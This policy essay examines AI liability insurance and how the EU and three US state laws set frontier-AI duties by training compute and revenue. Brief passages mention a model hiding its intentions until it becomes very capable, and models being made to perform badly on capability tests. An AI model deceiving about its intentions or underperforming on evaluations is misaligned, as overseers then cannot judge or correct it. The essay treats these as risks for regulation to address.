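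The law also affects what an insurer tries to prevent. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a firm against its industry's usual practice. A single insurer covering every firm might want to keep that standard low, because better practice at one firm could make the others look negligent. Strict liability removes this incentive, and Trout thinks it would work better with mandatory insurance.

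Insurance can cover a firm's accidents, but it is a poor tool against crime because attackers can't buy cover for harm they intend. An insurer could still require an AI firm to guard against misuse if the firm were liable for it. Harm that spreads thinly across society or appears decades later is also hard to insure, because it is hard to trace to a firm.

Several people making the case for AI insurance work for companies that would gain business if it were required. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which helps insurers assess AI risks, though he says the company did not fund the paper. He is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose contributors include staff from AIUC, insurers and the broker Aon.

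That does not make them wrong. Trout's 2025 paper reverses his earlier view that inability to pay was the industry's main distortion, a change that someone just trying to sell insurance would have had little reason to make. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, a shorter article Trout wrote with two of AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, is less careful. It says a safety institute that car insurers set up in 1959 contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but most of that fall came before the institute existed.

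### Harm that money cannot repair

Payment cannot bring back the dead, and a large enough disaster could leave no working courts or insurers. Bloomberg Law says insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI does harm on a civilisational scale, and Trout calls existential risks uninsurable. A $2 billion policy would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss.

Liability's second purpose is to make firms careful in advance, which requires them to pay before a disaster. Trout suggests that the government could charge AI firms a premium for risks that no private insurer will take. The policy might never pay out if the worst happened, so the premium would in effect be a tax on dangerous activity. The revenue could fund safety research in the meantime. Someone would still have to estimate the danger to set the premium. The right charge is $10 billion a year if the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss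 is 1%, but $100 million if the chance is 0.01%.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging firms through the courts instead. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the firm would pay extra damages for the risk it took. If there were about 100 such cases for every $1 trillion disaster, each would carry an extra charge of $10 billion. Firms would then pay for the risk before a disaster left them unable to, but a charge that large would also give them a strong reason to hide these cases.

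Preventing insurable accidents may also help prevent uninsurable ones if both have the same causes. Better containment, for instance, could stop an agent from damaging one company's systems or a whole country's. But insurers might have no smaller accidents to learn from in some of the worst cases, such as a model that hides its intentions until it is very capable.

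## Which firms should be covered: rules set by size

Insurers that cannot tell a careful AI firm from a careless one may have to base premiums on size, and lawmakers have mostly settled for size too. If risk grows with scale, it makes sense for a firm's duties to grow with scale, rather than for every firm to face the same safeguards. A firm with a weak model and few customers would have few duties and take on more as it grew. This works only if lawmakers measure the kind of scale that makes a firm dangerous.

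### How the laws measure size

The main laws all start with training compute, measured as the number of individual operations, such as multiplications. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which places it in the Act's top tier, for "systemic risk". California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and apply the heaviest duties only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

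| | Training compute | Size of the firm | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | No test | Duties since August 2, 2025, fines since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue | Audits from January 1, 2028 |
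| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Not law |

New York's lawmakers first used training cost instead of revenue. Their original bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). The governor signed it in December 2025, and the following March she signed an amendment she had negotiated. The amendment adopted California's revenue test for large developers (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A firm that spends heavily on training before it has many customers therefore has lighter duties than it would have had under the original bill.

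The EU has two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This lower tier covers many companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published their summaries. Providers in the top tier must also test their models for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

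California's tiers depend on revenue. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, every developer of a model above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risk from using their models internally.

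The other two states copied most of this but set shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Senate's version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both allow 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that a firm that crosses the revenue threshold after 2028 will have 90 days before the annual audit requirement applies. The Senate's version of SB 315 bars the firm and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the firm from making payment depend on the audit's result.

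### What each measure misses

| Measure | Kind of scale it follows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Capability | How much people use the model, and gains from better training methods |
| Revenue | Organisational scale and paid use | Free use, internal use and how dangerous the use is |
| Research spending | Organisational scale, and capability still in development | Use by customers |

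A revenue threshold leaves the most surprising gap. A start-up could raise $5 billion, train a model with 10²⁷ operations and use it only for its own research. With no revenue, it would not count as a large developer, so California would not require it to publish a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of internal use. It also would not have to publish a report on the model, because that duty begins only when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the law's requirements for this firm are weakest on internal use, which Anthropic considers the more likely source of a catastrophe.

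Anthropic's spending test would close much of this gap, since the start-up would be covered once it spent more than $1 billion on research in a year.

A revenue test also lags behind a firm's growth. A firm that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2.8 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. The test can also cover firms that do little AI business, because it counts income of every kind. A carmaker with $50 billion in sales would count as a large developer as soon as it trained one model above the compute threshold, even if only its own engineers used the model. Anthropic favors counting only revenue from AI.

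The EU can take use into account, because the Commission can place a model in the top tier even if its training compute was below the threshold, and one criterion is reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a method for measuring reach in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. They are concerned with harms such as bias, which matter more when a model is widely used. Counting business users comes closer to measuring exposure than anything in the American laws, but it treats a business that asks for one translation a week the same as one that runs agents all night.

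None of these thresholds counts hours of autonomous agent work. If two firms each earn $600 million, one from a translation service and the other from agents that spend 50 million hours a year operating customers' computers, the state laws give them the same duties. A regulator could ask firms to report agent hours, since they already meter use for billing, but it would have to define those hours carefully. If one agent directs ten others for an hour, the firm could count one hour or eleven. Hours also differ in risk, since an agent summarising documents is much less dangerous than one with an administrator's password.

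### When the smaller firm does more harm

A firm's expected harm depends on its failure rate and the average harm per failure as well as the amount of use, so even a perfect measure of use would not be enough to identify the more dangerous firm. In this invented example, a large firm has 100 times as many uses as each of three small ones.

| | Uses a year | Failure rate | Average harm | Expected harm |
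|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, careful firm | 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | $1 million | $100 million |
| Small firm that fails 10 times as often | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Small firm that fails 200 times as often | 100 million | 1 in 500,000 | $1 million | $200 million |
| Small firm that fails 10 times as often and contains failures badly | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | $20 million | $200 million |

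If a large firm's AI is used 100 times as often as a small firm's, the small firm does more expected harm only if each use is more than 100 times as dangerous. That is a big difference, but a small firm could reach it by giving an agent broad access with no monitoring.

Suppose an inspection programme costs any firm $20 million a year and halves its expected harm. At the large firm, it prevents $50 million of harm. At the small firm that only fails ten times as often, it prevents $5 million, so exempting that firm makes sense. At either of the other two small firms, it would prevent $100 million. But a regulator usually cannot tell these small firms apart until something goes wrong.

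Fifty small firms with $10 million of expected harm each would together account for five times as much expected harm as the large firm. The full programme would cost them $1 billion in total and prevent only $250 million of harm, so it still wouldn't be worthwhile. A lighter duty that cost each firm $1 million and cut its expected harm by a fifth would prevent $2 million of harm at each. This favours something like California's lower tier over a complete exemption, provided that its duties reduce harm, which publishing a list of supported languages probably doesn't.

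### Small firms and open weights

The case for sparing small firms is that they have fewer uses in which something can go wrong, and that fixed costs take a larger share of their income. Lighter rules also help newcomers compete with the leaders. France and Germany pushed the EU to raise its compute threshold partly to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). New York exempts academic AI research by its accredited universities, however much compute it uses.

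A firm that publishes its model's weights cannot be assumed to have low exposure. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so its use can grow enormously without bringing the developer any revenue or leaving a record. Users can also remove the safety training. If a problem appears in a closed model, its developer can suspend every copy, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

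Exempt firms may also be close behind covered ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. If that lag applied to hacking, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, by about January 2027. Imposing strict duties only on closed models would then give defenders about four months to prepare, though the lag may be longer for a particular dangerous skill than for general ability. Four months is enough to fix many software flaws, but it is a short time to prepare for biological attacks.

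Open weights and small firms are separate problems, since large companies such as Meta and Alibaba have also released their models' weights. The EU treats the two separately. It exempts some open-source models from its documentation duties, but not models in the systemic-risk tier, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

California's rules do not distinguish between open and closed models. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue could therefore release the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without publishing any assessment of its catastrophic risks. Releasing weights is irreversible, so it would be a better trigger for a risk assessment than revenue. A small firm might struggle to pay for an assessment, but a government testing centre could carry it out, and few small firms train models that large.

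### Thresholds that go out of date

As the technology improves, a fixed compute threshold becomes inaccurate in two opposite ways. First, it misses dangerous models because developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in eight months and 2 × 10²⁵ in a little over two years, well below the threshold in all three states.

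This has already happened to some extent. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model. The company's published figures imply that training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests.

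The same fixed threshold also catches more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, because developers keep spending more on training. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass Europe's lower threshold within months.

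Raising the threshold would exempt models behind the frontier, but it would also exempt dangerous models that are more efficient. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have supported revising the EU's threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption that a model is risky. Rebuttals can exempt harmless models above the threshold without changing it. The Commission can individually designate dangerous models below the threshold, but only if it knows about them.

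The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law, but by April the Commission had not committed to doing so. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can check this.

Those criteria favour a threshold based on compute. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do until it exists. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. A law could combine the two by using a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which developers have further obligations. Developers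 would then have a reason to make their models perform badly on the tests, so an independent party would have to run the tests.

### Whom size rules favour

Critics of common standards fear that the largest firms will use them to keep out competitors. A rule with a revenue threshold is less open to that objection because it exempts the smallest firms. Anthropic's proposal would cover Anthropic and exempt any rival below both of its size thresholds, which is some evidence that the company isn't trying to exclude start-ups. But such a rule can be hardest on firms that have just become serious competitors. If the threshold were $500 million in revenue and the full duties cost $20 million a year, a firm with revenue of $499 million would spend nothing on them. A firm with $501 million would spend 4% of its revenue, and one with $67 billion about 0.03%.

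Fines can also weigh more heavily on small firms than on large ones. A first violation costs at most $1 million in New York, and the Illinois Senate's version of SB 315 has the same limit. A firm with Anthropic's recent revenue earns that in about eight minutes. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For the same firm, 3% would be about $2 billion. For a company earning €100 million, €15 million would be 15% of turnover. Anthropic recommends penalties that rise with global revenue, which would cost it far more than the state fines.

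A sharp threshold gives firms a reason to stay just below it. Many French labour rules begin when a company reaches 50 employees, and the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French firms stopped at 49. Suppose an AI firm keeps 20% of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, and new duties costing $20 million begin at $500 million in revenue. The firm would need another $100 million in revenue to pay for them, so it would rather earn $499 million than anything from $500 million to about $600 million.

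Leading AI firms are unlikely to hold back sales to stay under a revenue threshold. A firm growing sevenfold a year would go from $500 million to $600 million in about five weeks, and stopping there would mean giving up billions. Avoiding a compute threshold is more plausible. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could cut the training run by 5%, and the model would probably lose very little capability.

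A firm cannot escape the state laws by splitting into small companies, because affiliates' revenue counts, or by dividing training into stages, because later fine-tuning counts towards the compute total. But the laws' definitions do not mention distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a larger one. A developer could release a distilled model with much of the larger model's ability and argue that it falls far below the threshold because the larger model's compute doesn't count.
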